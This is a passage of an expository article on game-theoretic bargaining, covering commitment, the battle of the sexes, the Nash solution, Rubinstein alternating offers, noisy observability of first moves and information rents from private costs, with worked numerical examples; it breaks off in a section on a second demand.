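# Commitment Races and Bargaining When Agents Hide What a Deal Is Worth to Them

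## The bargaining problem and its basic game

Bargaining is the process by which parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. Economists have long studied it, and its modern mathematical treatment begins with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash described two people who could both gain by working together "in more than one way", and gave as examples trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union. Bargaining is difficult because the two sides must choose among these ways, and if there were only one, and both gained by it, they would have little to discuss.

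Suppose two firms can sell a joint product only if both use the same plug design, and each firm already has its own. Firm A says it will go ahead with A's plug, and Firm B replies that it will go ahead with B's. Both then repeat themselves. Either firm could end the standoff on any turn by agreeing, and either would earn more on the other's terms than from having no product. Bargaining theory is meant to explain who gives way, how long it takes, and what each side could do beforehand to make the other more likely to yield.

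### Demands, commitments and credible plans

A demand is the outcome an agent says it will settle for, and the agent may restate it on each of its turns. An agent accepts by agreeing to the other side's demand as it stands, which ends the bargaining. The two sides are in a standoff while their demands are incompatible and neither accepts. The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they never make a deal; for the two firms, it is the profit each would earn without the joint product.

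Agents often do not know these values for each other. A may be unsure whether B would profit from a product with A's plug or only break even. Game theorists treat these as two types of B. A type is a possible version of an agent, defined by private facts such as how much it values a deal. B knows its type, but A can only assign probabilities to the two types.

A commitment is a step that prevents an agent from changing its demand later, or leaves it worse off if it does, such as a supply contract with a heavy penalty for switching plugs. Restating a demand does not do this by itself. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) show why commitment matters with an example in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. A competitor is deciding whether to enter a market with a single incumbent. If it stays out, the competitor gets 1 and the incumbent 5. If it enters and the incumbent cooperates, each gets 2, and if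 it enters and the incumbent starts a price war, each gets 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates. In the other, the competitor stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. But the incumbent would not want to carry out that plan if the competitor entered, because fighting would then bring it 0 and cooperating would bring it 2. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows their strategy. The only subgame perfect equilibrium of the entry game is the one in which the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates.

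Osborne and Rubinstein add, however, that deterrence works if the incumbent can decide at the start to fight and cannot reconsider, because the plan to fight is then a real option. The incumbent gets 5 instead of 2 because it has removed its own ability to respond sensibly later.

### The 3/1 game

The plug dispute reduces to a game in which each side has two choices. For simplicity, disagreement is worth 0 to both agents, and each agent values its own favourite at 3 and the other's favourite at 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

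| | B plays A's option | B plays B's option |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays A's option** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays B's option** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This is a version of the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players do better if their choices match, but each prefers a different match. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Here both agents choose once, at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

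To find the equilibria, let *q* be the probability that B plays A's option. A then expects 3*q* from playing its own option and 1 − *q* from playing B's, and these are equal when *q* = 1/4. A does best to insist on its own option when *q* is above 1/4 and to yield when *q* is below it. At exactly 1/4, A does equally well with either option or any mixture of the two. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same calculation holds for B.

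Three pairs of strategies are consistent with this. A always insists and B always yields, for payoffs of 3 and 1. B always insists and A always yields, for payoffs of 1 and 3. Or each plays its own favourite with probability 3/4 and the other's with probability 1/4, which leaves the other side exactly indifferent and so willing to randomise in the same way. This last one is the mixed equilibrium, and it goes badly:

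| | B insists (3/4) | B yields (1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists (3/4)** | 9/16: no match | 3/16: A's option |
| **A yields (1/4)** | 3/16: B's option | 1/16: no match |

The agents fail to match with probability 9/16 + 1/16, or 5/8. Each gets 3 with probability 3/16 and 1 with probability 3/16, for an expected payoff of 3/4. That is less than the 1 an agent would get in the equilibrium where it always yields and the other always insists. Neither agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Always yielding, for example, would still give it 3/4, because its opponent insists only three-quarters of the time.

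Osborne and Rubinstein work the same example with payoffs of 2 and 1 and find the same pattern, with a failure rate of 5/9 and an expected payoff of 2/3. In general, if an agent's favourite is worth *h* and the other option *l*, each agent insists on its favourite with probability *h*/(*h* + *l*) and has an expected payoff of *hl*/(*h* + *l*). Raising *h* therefore makes the agents insist more often and match less often. However large *h* becomes, the expected payoff stays below *l*, which is what an agent gets when both settle on the other's favourite.

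The payoffs alone do not determine which of the three equilibria to expect. Osborne and Rubinstein read the two orderly equilibria as conventions about who yields, for instance that the younger person gives way to the older. Such a convention requires a visible difference between the players. Osborne and Rubinstein read the mixed equilibrium as describing a population in which strangers meet at random, and some hold out for their favourite outcome while the rest compromise. With payoffs of 3 and 1, three-quarters of that population would hold out.

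A shared coin does better than any of these if fairness matters. Suppose both agents watch the same toss and play A's option on heads and B's option on tails. Their choices always match, and each has an expected payoff of 2. An agent that expects the other to follow the coin has no reason to deviate, even when it loses the toss. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It requires a signal that both agents can see and an expectation that both will follow it. An agent that hopes to get its favourite option every time has reason not to agree to the coin. It could also propose a weighted coin, and the two would then have to bargain over the weighting.

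### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Writers on commitment often use a different game, chicken, in which each player gains by standing firm if the other yields, and both lose badly if neither yields. Like the battle of the sexes, chicken has two equilibria in which one side yields, and a player who insists does worst when the other also insists. If both yield, they get a tolerable draw in chicken but fail to coordinate in the battle of the sexes, as when two firms each build their half of a product to fit the other's plug.

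An exercise in the chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* of Osborne (2004) can be compared directly with the 3/1 game. It uses Hawk–Dove, which has the same order of preferences as chicken. The preferences he specifies work out to payoffs of 0 each if both players are aggressive, 3 each if both are passive, and 6 for the aggressive player and 1 for the passive one if only one is aggressive. In the mixed equilibrium each player is aggressive with probability 3/4, the same as the rate of insistence in the 3/1 game. But the expected payoff is 3/2, which is more than the 1 that a player gets by yielding alone, because the chance that both are passive partly makes up for the times both are aggressive. In the 3/1 game the players also fail if both yield, so one of them has to insist.

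The prisoner's dilemma is less like the bargaining problem. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, two players who cooperate get 6 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 7 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. Mutual cooperation is the one outcome both prefer to this equilibrium, but they have no way to hold each other to it. They could reach it if each could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

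The same promise does not help the two firms, because both could happily sign "I will match if you match" and still disagree about which plug to use. Both matched outcomes in the 3/1 game are Pareto efficient, meaning no available change would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The agents agree that failure is wasteful but disagree about which efficient outcome should replace it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) makes this distinction while discussing conflict between future AI systems. He calls the prisoner's dilemma a collective action problem and separates it from bargaining problems, where agents may insist on different Pareto-efficient outcomes. He complains that people who have seen a solution to the prisoner's dilemma tend to assume that capable agents will handle bargaining problems as well.

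The distinction between collective action problems and bargaining problems is not sharp, as DiGiovanni notes. If players in a prisoner's dilemma can make binding agreements that include lotteries, they also have something to bargain over, so the ability to enforce agreements can turn a collective action problem into a bargaining problem. With Osborne and Rubinstein's numbers, one player could propose a lottery with equal chances of mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only the proposer defects. On average, the proposer would get 6.5 and the other player 3. Both would do better than under mutual defection, and the proposer would do better than under mutual cooperation.

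Sensible agents can still end up with 0 each. DiGiovanni explains this by distinguishing ex ante judgments of a choice, based on what the agent knew when it chose, from ex post judgments, based on how things turned out. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will yield. A expects 0.9 from insisting and 0.7 from yielding, so it insists. If B holds the same belief about A, both insist and both get 0. Ex post, each would have preferred almost any other outcome, but neither miscalculated. Their beliefs were too optimistic when taken together, and neither could have found that out before choosing.

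### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's own approach was to set aside the moves and ask what agreement two rational bargainers should expect to reach. Let *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> be the utilities that an agreement gives to A and B, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> their utilities from the disagreement outcome. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

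among all feasible agreements, lotteries included, that leave neither side worse off than disagreement.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a solution should satisfy. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) restates them in plain terms. Efficiency requires that no other agreement would make both players better off. Symmetry requires that swapping the players' labels makes no difference. Invariance means that the units of utility do not matter. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that deleting options other than the chosen one leaves the choice unchanged.

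The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the product is largest at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery with a small weight on that point and the rest on (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where utilities sum to 2. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution. Shrinking the square to the actual feasible set removes only options that the players did not choose, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

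In the 3/1 game, let *p* be the probability of A's option in a lottery between the two matched outcomes. A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* and B's is 3 − 2*p*. The product of these payoffs is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3 for choosing either option for certain. The Nash solution is therefore a fair coin flip between the two options. Nash remarked that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

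Applying the formula requires knowing the feasible agreements, the disagreement outcome, and how strongly each side prefers one agreement to another. Choices between lotteries reveal the strength of these preferences. For example, B's payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 mean that B is indifferent between A's plug for certain and a one-in-three chance of its own plug with no deal otherwise. There is no need to compare A's satisfaction with B's, and multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten still gives the fair coin as the solution. In Nash's illustration, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book and a pen, and the solution gives Bill a utility gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Because each gain is measured on a separate scale, these figures do not show that Bill did better.

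Under Nash's formula, a bargainer gains nothing by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, but it can gain by misreporting how much it values one outcome relative to the others. Suppose B claims that A's plug is worth 0 to it, the same as no deal, when the true figure is 1. The formula then sets the chance of A's plug at 1/4, which raises B's true expected payoff from 2 to 2.5 and lowers A's from 2 to 1.5. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Without that knowledge, two agents could sincerely agree to use his formula and still disagree about which payoffs to put into it.

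The bargainers might not agree on the formula either. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which differs from Nash's. The difference matters little in the 3/1 game, because any efficient and symmetric rule must give each side 2. In an asymmetric game, each bargainer could sincerely defend whichever rule favors it.

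The axioms also don't specify how two agents would reach the solution. Rasmusen considers the simplest model of bargaining over a pie: both players name a share at the same time, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. An even split is an equilibrium, but so are 70–30, 80–20 and every division in between. Nash's original setting also assumed that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations where threats play a role, so the bargainers partly choose what happens if they don't reach a deal.

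### How an agent answers a demand already on the table

An agent's response to a commitment also depends on how it makes decisions, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should decide. Suppose A knows, before it chooses, that B has irrevocably committed to B's own option. A gets 1 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. A causal agent picks the act with the best effects. It accepts, because refusing cannot undo B's commitment. An evidential agent picks the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. It also accepts, because if it learned that it had refused, it would expect to get 0. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present information, in this case before it knew of B's commitment. If B can predict A's policy and commits only against agents that give in, a policy of refusing would have kept B from committing. The updateless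 agent may therefore refuse even when it knows that B has committed and that it will get 0 instead of 1.

Whether refusing is a good policy for A depends on how likely B is to commit anyway. Suppose that without a commitment they would toss a fair coin, with an expected value of 2 to A, and that B commits with probability *r* even when it foresees a refusal. A policy of refusing then has an expected value of 2(1 − *r*). If A's policy is to accept, B always commits and A gets 1. Refusing is therefore better only if *r* is below one half. An updateless agent gives in, like the other agents, to a B that would commit regardless.

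Causal and evidential agents respond differently when a demand carries information. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmail case in which a researcher predicts whether a wealthy trading agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. Once the message has arrived, paying indicates that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent does not, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

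In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a relative of the updateless view. They list Wei Dai's 2009 work, where the updateless approach originated, among similar ideas. Their agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere someone runs or predicts that procedure. They argue that this agent resists blackmail without committing in advance. It also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin, because the twin will reach the same conclusion.

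Having a twin is much less useful in the 3/1 game. If both agents reason identically about whether to insist or yield, they make the same choice and get nothing. Without a shared signal, the best they can do is for each to insist independently with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of 1. This is more than they get in the mixed equilibrium but much less than they get with the coin. Updateless agents who are not twins have a further problem. DiGiovanni argues that if each declines to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing a simultaneous game of chicken, with the same reasons to commit first as any other pair.

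## How turn order decides who gives way

When the two agents in the 3/1 game choose at the same time, there are three equilibria. If A instead picks first and B sees the pick before choosing, B will match it, because B gets a positive payoff by matching either option and 0 by not matching. A can foresee this, so it picks the option it prefers and gets 3, while B gets 1. B could announce beforehand that it will play its own preferred option whatever A does, but subgame perfection rules out that plan, just as it ruled out the incumbent's price war.

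A's visible choice works as a commitment because A cannot take it back. In the plug dispute, neither firm is bound by its demand, and the outcome depends on when the turns stop.

### The last demand that still gets an answer

Suppose both firms have already demanded their own plugs and now take turns, with A going first. On its turn, a firm either accepts the other's plug or restates its own demand. Both know how many turns there will be, and if neither has accepted by the end, both get 0. A payoff that arrives one turn later is worth only a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, which economists call the discount factor. With *d* = 0.9, a payoff of 3 on the next turn is worth 2.7 now.

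The way to solve this game is to start at the end and work backwards. With four turns, B has the last one:

| Turn | Firm | Accepting is worth | Restating is worth | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | accept |
| 3 | A | 1 | 2.7, because B accepts on turn 4 | restate |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.81, because A restates and B accepts on turn 4 | accept |
| 1 | A | 1 | 2.7, because B accepts on turn 2 | restate |

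A restates its demand once, and B accepts on turn 2. B could hold out until turn 4, but it would only get the same deal later. Valued from turn 1, the deal is worth 2.7 to A and 0.9 to B.

Moving last is a handicap here. A has no turn left to accept a demand that B makes on turn 4, so repeating the demand then would only destroy the deal. A moves on turn 3 and makes the last demand that B can still accept.

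With a fifth turn, A must answer last, so it accepts B's plug on turn 1. A gets 1 and B gets 3. A sixth turn would reverse the result again. The result also flips between a schedule of 1,000 turns and one of 1,001, although the firms don't get past turn 2 in either case.

This pattern requires *d* to be above 1/3. The firm that makes the last answerable demand must prefer a payoff of 3 one turn later to a payoff of 1 now, which means 3*d* > 1. If *d* is lower, a payoff of 3 one turn later is worth less than 1 now, so whichever firm moves first accepts immediately.

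The calculation also works only if both firms know exactly which turn is the last. A vague risk that the talks will collapse is not enough. Rasmusen points out that, for two risk-neutral players with the same discount factor, discounting can represent the chance of a breakdown. If the talks have a 10 percent chance of collapsing permanently after every turn, the firms' position is the same as if *d* were 0.9 and there were no last turn.

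Without a last turn, either firm can be the one that yields, and the turn order does not determine which. Suppose A always restates and B always accepts. B gains nothing by holding out, because A will restate and B will get its 1 two turns later. A has no reason to accept as long as 3*d* is greater than 1. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which B always restates and A always accepts. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes similar equilibria in the war of attrition, a contest in which both sides bear the cost of waiting until one gives in. In those equilibria, one player always stops and the other always continues. In this kind of equilibrium, a firm gives way because it expects the other never to.

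### Divisible offers

The result is very different when the two sides can propose any division. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) considered two players who take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next one. There is no last round, but if both players discount by a factor *d* each round, the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium.

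Let *x* be the share that a proposer keeps. A player who rejects a proposal becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The proposer must therefore leave the other side at least *dx* and has no reason to leave more. So 1 − *x* = *dx*, which gives

*x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526, and the other player accepts at once and gets 0.474. The advantage of going first shrinks as players lose less by waiting. With *d* = 0.98, the first proposer gets about half a percentage point more than an even split, and the advantage disappears as *d* approaches 1.

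To see why there is no other equilibrium, let *M* be the largest share a proposer gets in any equilibrium and *m* the smallest. A responder can always reject and propose next, so it never accepts less than *dm*, and *M* is at most 1 − *dm*. A responder also accepts anything above *dM*, so *m* is at least 1 − *dM*. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives *M* − *m* ≤ *d*(*M* − *m*). Since *d* is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

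Patience matters more than turn order. If A's discount factor is *a* and B's is *b*, the same reasoning gives A a share of (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) when A proposes first. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, A gets 0.714 if it goes first and 0.643 if it goes second. Rubinstein also analysed players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of discounting. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other player, it gets the whole pie.

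The even split depends on both sides having the right to make offers. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, shows that with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the proposer demands everything and the other player accepts. More rounds do not help the responder, B, if only A may propose. Let *s* be the most that B could get in any equilibrium. B would accept anything above *ds* now, so A never needs to offer more than *ds*. Therefore *s* cannot exceed *ds*, which means *s* = 0. The right to make counteroffers is thus worth nearly half the pie to B, at least when A knows what the deal is worth to B.

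A known last round still favours whoever makes the last proposal, but with a divisible pie this advantage fades as the last round moves further away. With *d* = 0.9, the first proposer's share depends on the number of rounds as follows:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 51 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's share | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.910 | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.691 | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.526 |

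Adding a round makes a large difference when there are only a few rounds and almost none when there are fifty. But in the plug dispute, an extra round switches which side wins, no matter how many rounds there are.

### Why two fixed demands are different

The difference comes from how small a concession can be. Suppose A always demands three-quarters of a pie, B always settles for one quarter, and *d* is 0.9. When it is B's turn to propose, B can offer A 0.70. A accepts, because waiting a round for 0.75 is worth only 0.675. B gets 0.30 instead of 0.25, so the original strategies are not an equilibrium. In the plug dispute, B cannot ask A for such a small concession. The only alternative to A's plug is B's plug, which is worth 1 to A, and A would rather wait a turn for its own, which is worth 3.

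van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, showed that this problem already arises with ordinary money, because there is no coin smaller than a cent. They assumed that each player would rather have the whole sum one round later than the whole sum less one cent now. Any efficient division can then be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, their condition covers sums up to $36.50 if a round takes a day, $876 if it takes an hour and $52,576 if it takes a minute. Two people who divide $50,000 by exchanging offers every minute could thus end up with any split, including one in which one of them gets everything.

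For the two plugs, the same condition is that a firm would rather have 3 next turn than 1 now, which again means *d* > 1/3. Muthoo (1991), in *A Note on Bargaining over a Finite Number of Feasible Agreements*, reached the same conclusion for any finite set of agreements, if the rounds are short enough.

Agreement can also come late, even when neither player has private information. In van Damme and colleagues' construction, both players follow a path that ends in an agreement after many rounds. If either player leaves the path, both switch to an equilibrium in which the one who left gets nothing. This threat keeps them on the path despite the delay.

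These results are consistent with Rubinstein's. If the length of a round stays fixed and the coin gets smaller, all the equilibria converge on his division. When waiting a round reduces a deal's value by 10 percent, for example, the gap between a proposer's best and worst equilibrium shares is less than ten cents. But van Damme and colleagues object that his model includes a tiny loss from waiting but leaves out an equally tiny obstacle to small concessions. They doubt that either would affect real bargainers much. The objection is stronger in the plug dispute, where the smallest concession is two-thirds of what a firm hopes to get.

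The result depends on the players' payoffs during disagreement as well as on divisibility. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let a separate game determine these payoffs in each round, as when two firms keep competing while they negotiate. They found that Rubinstein's alternating offers can then have several perfect equilibria.

The firms could make their dispute divisible by adding side payments or a lottery. Suppose each may propose any lottery between the two plugs, and the result binds both. Their expected payoffs always add up to 4, so Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer 4/(1 + *d*), or 2.105 with *d* = 0.9, and the other firm 1.895. If A proposes first, A's plug has a 55 percent chance of being chosen. As *d* approaches 1, the chance approaches 50 percent, which is also the Nash solution. The firm that would have won under fixed demands would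 do worse with a lottery, since it expects 2.7 or 3 from the old procedure.

Rasmusen's own model shows that small adjustments can lead to a unique division without any turn order. The two sides simultaneously choose how tough to be. Being tougher increases a side's share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, and the only equilibrium is an even split. In his first example, the talks break down half the time, but he can make that rate as low as he likes by changing how sharply the risk rises with toughness.

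### A first move that the other side may not see

A's advantage from moving first in the 3/1 game depends on B seeing the move. If B sees nothing, it faces the same decision as in the simultaneous game, and all three equilibria return. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

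An example with two firms building factories shows how this can happen. The leader builds first, and each cell gives its payoff first.

| | Follower builds small | Follower builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader builds large** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Leader builds small** | 5, 2 | 2, 3 |

The follower wants to build small if the leader has built large, and large if the leader has built small. If the follower sees the leader's factory clearly, the leader builds large and gets 4 instead of 2. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the follower gets a false report. A follower that is certain the leader builds large will dismiss any report of a small factory as an error and build small anyway. The leader can then build small and get 5, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always builds large. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the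 leader builds small, the follower builds large, and the leader gets 2.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the factory example, the leader builds large 99 percent of the time. A report of a small factory is then equally likely to be true or false, and the follower responds to it by building large about one time in three. This is just enough to stop the leader from preferring to build small. The leader expects 3.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the point to more players. Apart from games with special coincidences among the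 payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately available when there is a little noise.

Laboratory evidence favours the reply. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had people play three versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different quality of signal. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction and gave some support to the mixed equilibrium. The published paper covers four versions of the game and again reports no support for his prediction among experienced players.

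Noise affects the 3/1 game differently. A's favourite outcome remains an equilibrium without randomising, because both agents are content to match on A's option even when they move simultaneously. But B's favourite outcome also becomes an equilibrium again. If B is convinced that A will yield, B will treat any sign that A has insisted as a mistake and play its own option, so A does better by yielding. A can be sure of getting 3 only if B cannot dismiss what it sees as a mistake.

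### Does an unseen order still matter?

People may use the order of moves to coordinate even when they cannot see the moves. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, starts with a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 5 and 1. One player chooses first, and the other knows this but not what the first player chose. Standard theory treats the game as simultaneous. Rapoport distinguishes priority in time from priority in information, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, who built game theory on information and set clock time aside. He conjectured that players would use the order to coordinate, so the first mover's favourite would come up more often. Having moved first would be the kind of visible difference that Osborne and Rubinstein's conventions about who yields depend on.

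Rapoport chose not to test this two-player game, partly because the effect of the order might be too transparent with only two players. One of his three experiments used groups of five who drew on a common pool of points. Each member requested an amount. If the total was no more than the pool contained, all of them got what they had requested, and otherwise they all got nothing. The 45 participants, undergraduates at the University of Haifa, each played 30 trials and rotated through the five positions. They knew their own position but not the earlier requests. Rapoport compared the results with those of an earlier experiment that used the same procedure and student population but showed each player the requests already made. These are the average requests across all conditions:

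| Position | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests hidden | 139 | 122 | 116 | 103 | 102 |
| Earlier requests shown | 172 | 135 | 125 | 104 | 102 |

Players who went earlier asked for more even when nobody could see their requests, although the difference was larger when others could. Later players also estimated that earlier players had asked for more. Turn order alone therefore produced part of the effect of a visible move.

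The effect depended on uncertainty about the pool. It was statistically significant when the pool could be anywhere from 250 to 750 points or from 0 to 1,000, but not when everyone knew that it held exactly 500. In that condition, average hidden requests fell only from 95 in first position to 85 in last. Because that condition is the closest to dividing a known amount, the experiment is weaker evidence about bargaining than the overall averages suggest. In the most uncertain condition, the average requests added up to 735 points, which would usually exceed the pool, since a pool drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000 is that large only about 27 percent of the time.

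A turn order that helps people choose between two equilibria might not help them sustain an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In *The limitations of the positional order effect*, Güth, Huck and Rapoport (1998) asked whether an unseen first move could support "silent threats" and behaviour outside equilibrium.

### Choosing when to move

So far the order of moves has been fixed in advance, but bargainers can often choose when to speak. In Hamilton and Slutsky's standard model from 1990, each of two firms may commit to an action in the first of two periods, or wait until the second and see what the other did. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, describe the trade-off in a model of this kind. A player who commits early forces the opponent to respond, while one who waits can choose the best reply to what the opponent has done. They found that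 most mixed equilibria of the original game do not survive when players can choose their timing.

The mixed equilibrium of the 3/1 game shows why. In it, B insists with probability 3/4, and A's expected payoff is 0.75 if both randomise at the same moment. A can do better by moving at a different time from B. If B randomises in the first period, A can wait, see the result and match it, which raises A's expected payoff to 1.5. If B intends to wait until the second period, A can commit first and get 3.

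In the remaining equilibria, one agent commits and the other waits. But each agent would like to be the one that commits, and if both do, they get 0. Their dispute over plugs is now a dispute over who goes first, with the same payoffs. If the agents can predict each other, the order may depend on which of them first works out facts about the other's decision, rather than on clock time.

A difference between the players can settle who leads. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), two firms with different costs choose how much to produce, and each may commit early or wait. Committing is riskier for the higher-cost firm. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore use risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do, and conclude that the low-cost firm leads. In the 3/1 game the agents are mirror images, so risk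 dominance favours neither agent's option. If A valued its own option at 5 instead of 3, risk dominance would favour A's option in the simultaneous game, because the product of the two agents' losses from failing to match would be 5 × 1 for A's option and 1 × 3 for B's.

### Taking turns at winning

Two agents that expect to face the same choice many times can share the gains by taking turns giving way. Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation", even if they could not talk. In *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, Lau and Mui (2005) worked out an equilibrium of this kind for the repeated battle of the sexes. The players choose simultaneously in each period, without a shared signal such as a coin toss.

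At first each player randomises between insisting and yielding. Once one insists while the other yields, they stop randomising and each copies what the other did in the previous period, so they take turns insisting. If either breaks the pattern, both return permanently to the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game.

With payoffs of 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per period, under Lau and Mui's formula each player insists with probability 0.57 during the jockeying, compared with 0.75 in the single game. Each expects a discounted average payoff of 1.81 per period, compared with 0.75 from repeating the single-game mixed equilibrium and 2 from a fresh coin toss every period. The players insist less because there is less to win, since the first to get its favourite can expect an average of 2.05 from then on and the other can expect 1.95.

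This arrangement works for any discount factor between 0 and 1, because a player gains nothing immediately by breaking the pattern. If it insists when it is the other's turn to win, the two fail to match and it gets 0 in that period instead of 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, only the prospect of later losses can deter a player from defecting.

Lau and Mui also found that alternating every period gives both players more than taking several wins in a row before switching, because longer runs raise the value of going first and make the players fight harder for it. The two firms could alternate this way if they regularly released new products, using A's plug for one and B's for the next, but not if they had to share a single standard for decades.

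Even in repeated play, alternation is only one of many subgame perfect equilibria. In another, A wins every time. Lau and Mui argue for switching every period because it gives the highest payoffs among the alternating patterns they compare, which may make it easier for players to settle on. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Bornstein and colleagues in which a significant percentage of participants took turns this way in several versions of chicken.

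## Hiding how much a deal is worth

In the turn-taking game, A could work out when B would accept because A knew what each plug was worth to B. Often only B knows this, and B may do better by keeping it private. Suppose A and B have 10 to divide, and going ahead costs B either 1 or 4, perhaps for refitting a factory. Only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and if B rejects it, there is no deal.

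A low-cost B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 1, so A can demand up to 9. A high-cost B needs 4, so A can demand at most 6. (If a demand leaves B exactly level, assume that B accepts, since A could always ask for a cent less.) A has two demands worth considering:

| A's demand | Low-cost B | High-cost B | A expects, if the chance of low cost is 1/2 | A expects, if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
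| 6 | accepts, keeps 3 | accepts, keeps 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | accepts, keeps 0 | refuses | 4.5 | 7.2 |

Demanding 9 is better for A than demanding 6 only when the chance that B has a low cost is above 2/3. If that chance is 1/2, A demands 6 and a low-cost B keeps 3. Economists call this 3 an information rent, an extra payoff that an agent gets because the other side does not know its type. If A knew that B's cost was 1, it would demand 9 and B would keep nothing. If the chance of low cost is 0.8, A demands 9 and the rent disappears. A makes this demand even though there is a one in five chance that B has a high cost and will refuse a deal that would have produced a gain of 6.

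### Claims that every type would make

A high-cost B would like to tell A about its cost. The trouble is that a low-cost B would say the same thing, because it costs nothing to say and might bring in 3. Suppose A starts with a chance of 1/2 for each type, and both types would claim a cost of 4. After hearing the claim, A puts the chance of low cost at

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2,

which is what A believed before. If a low-cost B made the claim only half as often as a high-cost B, the chance would fall to 1/3. But a low-cost B has no reason to hold back.

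The same reasoning applies to a demand that B keeps restating. If every type of B would restate it ten times, A learns no more from the tenth time than from the first. A learns something only if some types would have stopped by then, which requires that they lose more by continuing than the others do. B could also let an auditor verify its cost, or imitate an agent that never backs down.

### A second demand

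A can now make a second demand if B refuses the first. The chance that B has a low cost is 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. A would like to demand 9 and have every low-cost B accept at once, which would bring A 7.2 on average, as before.

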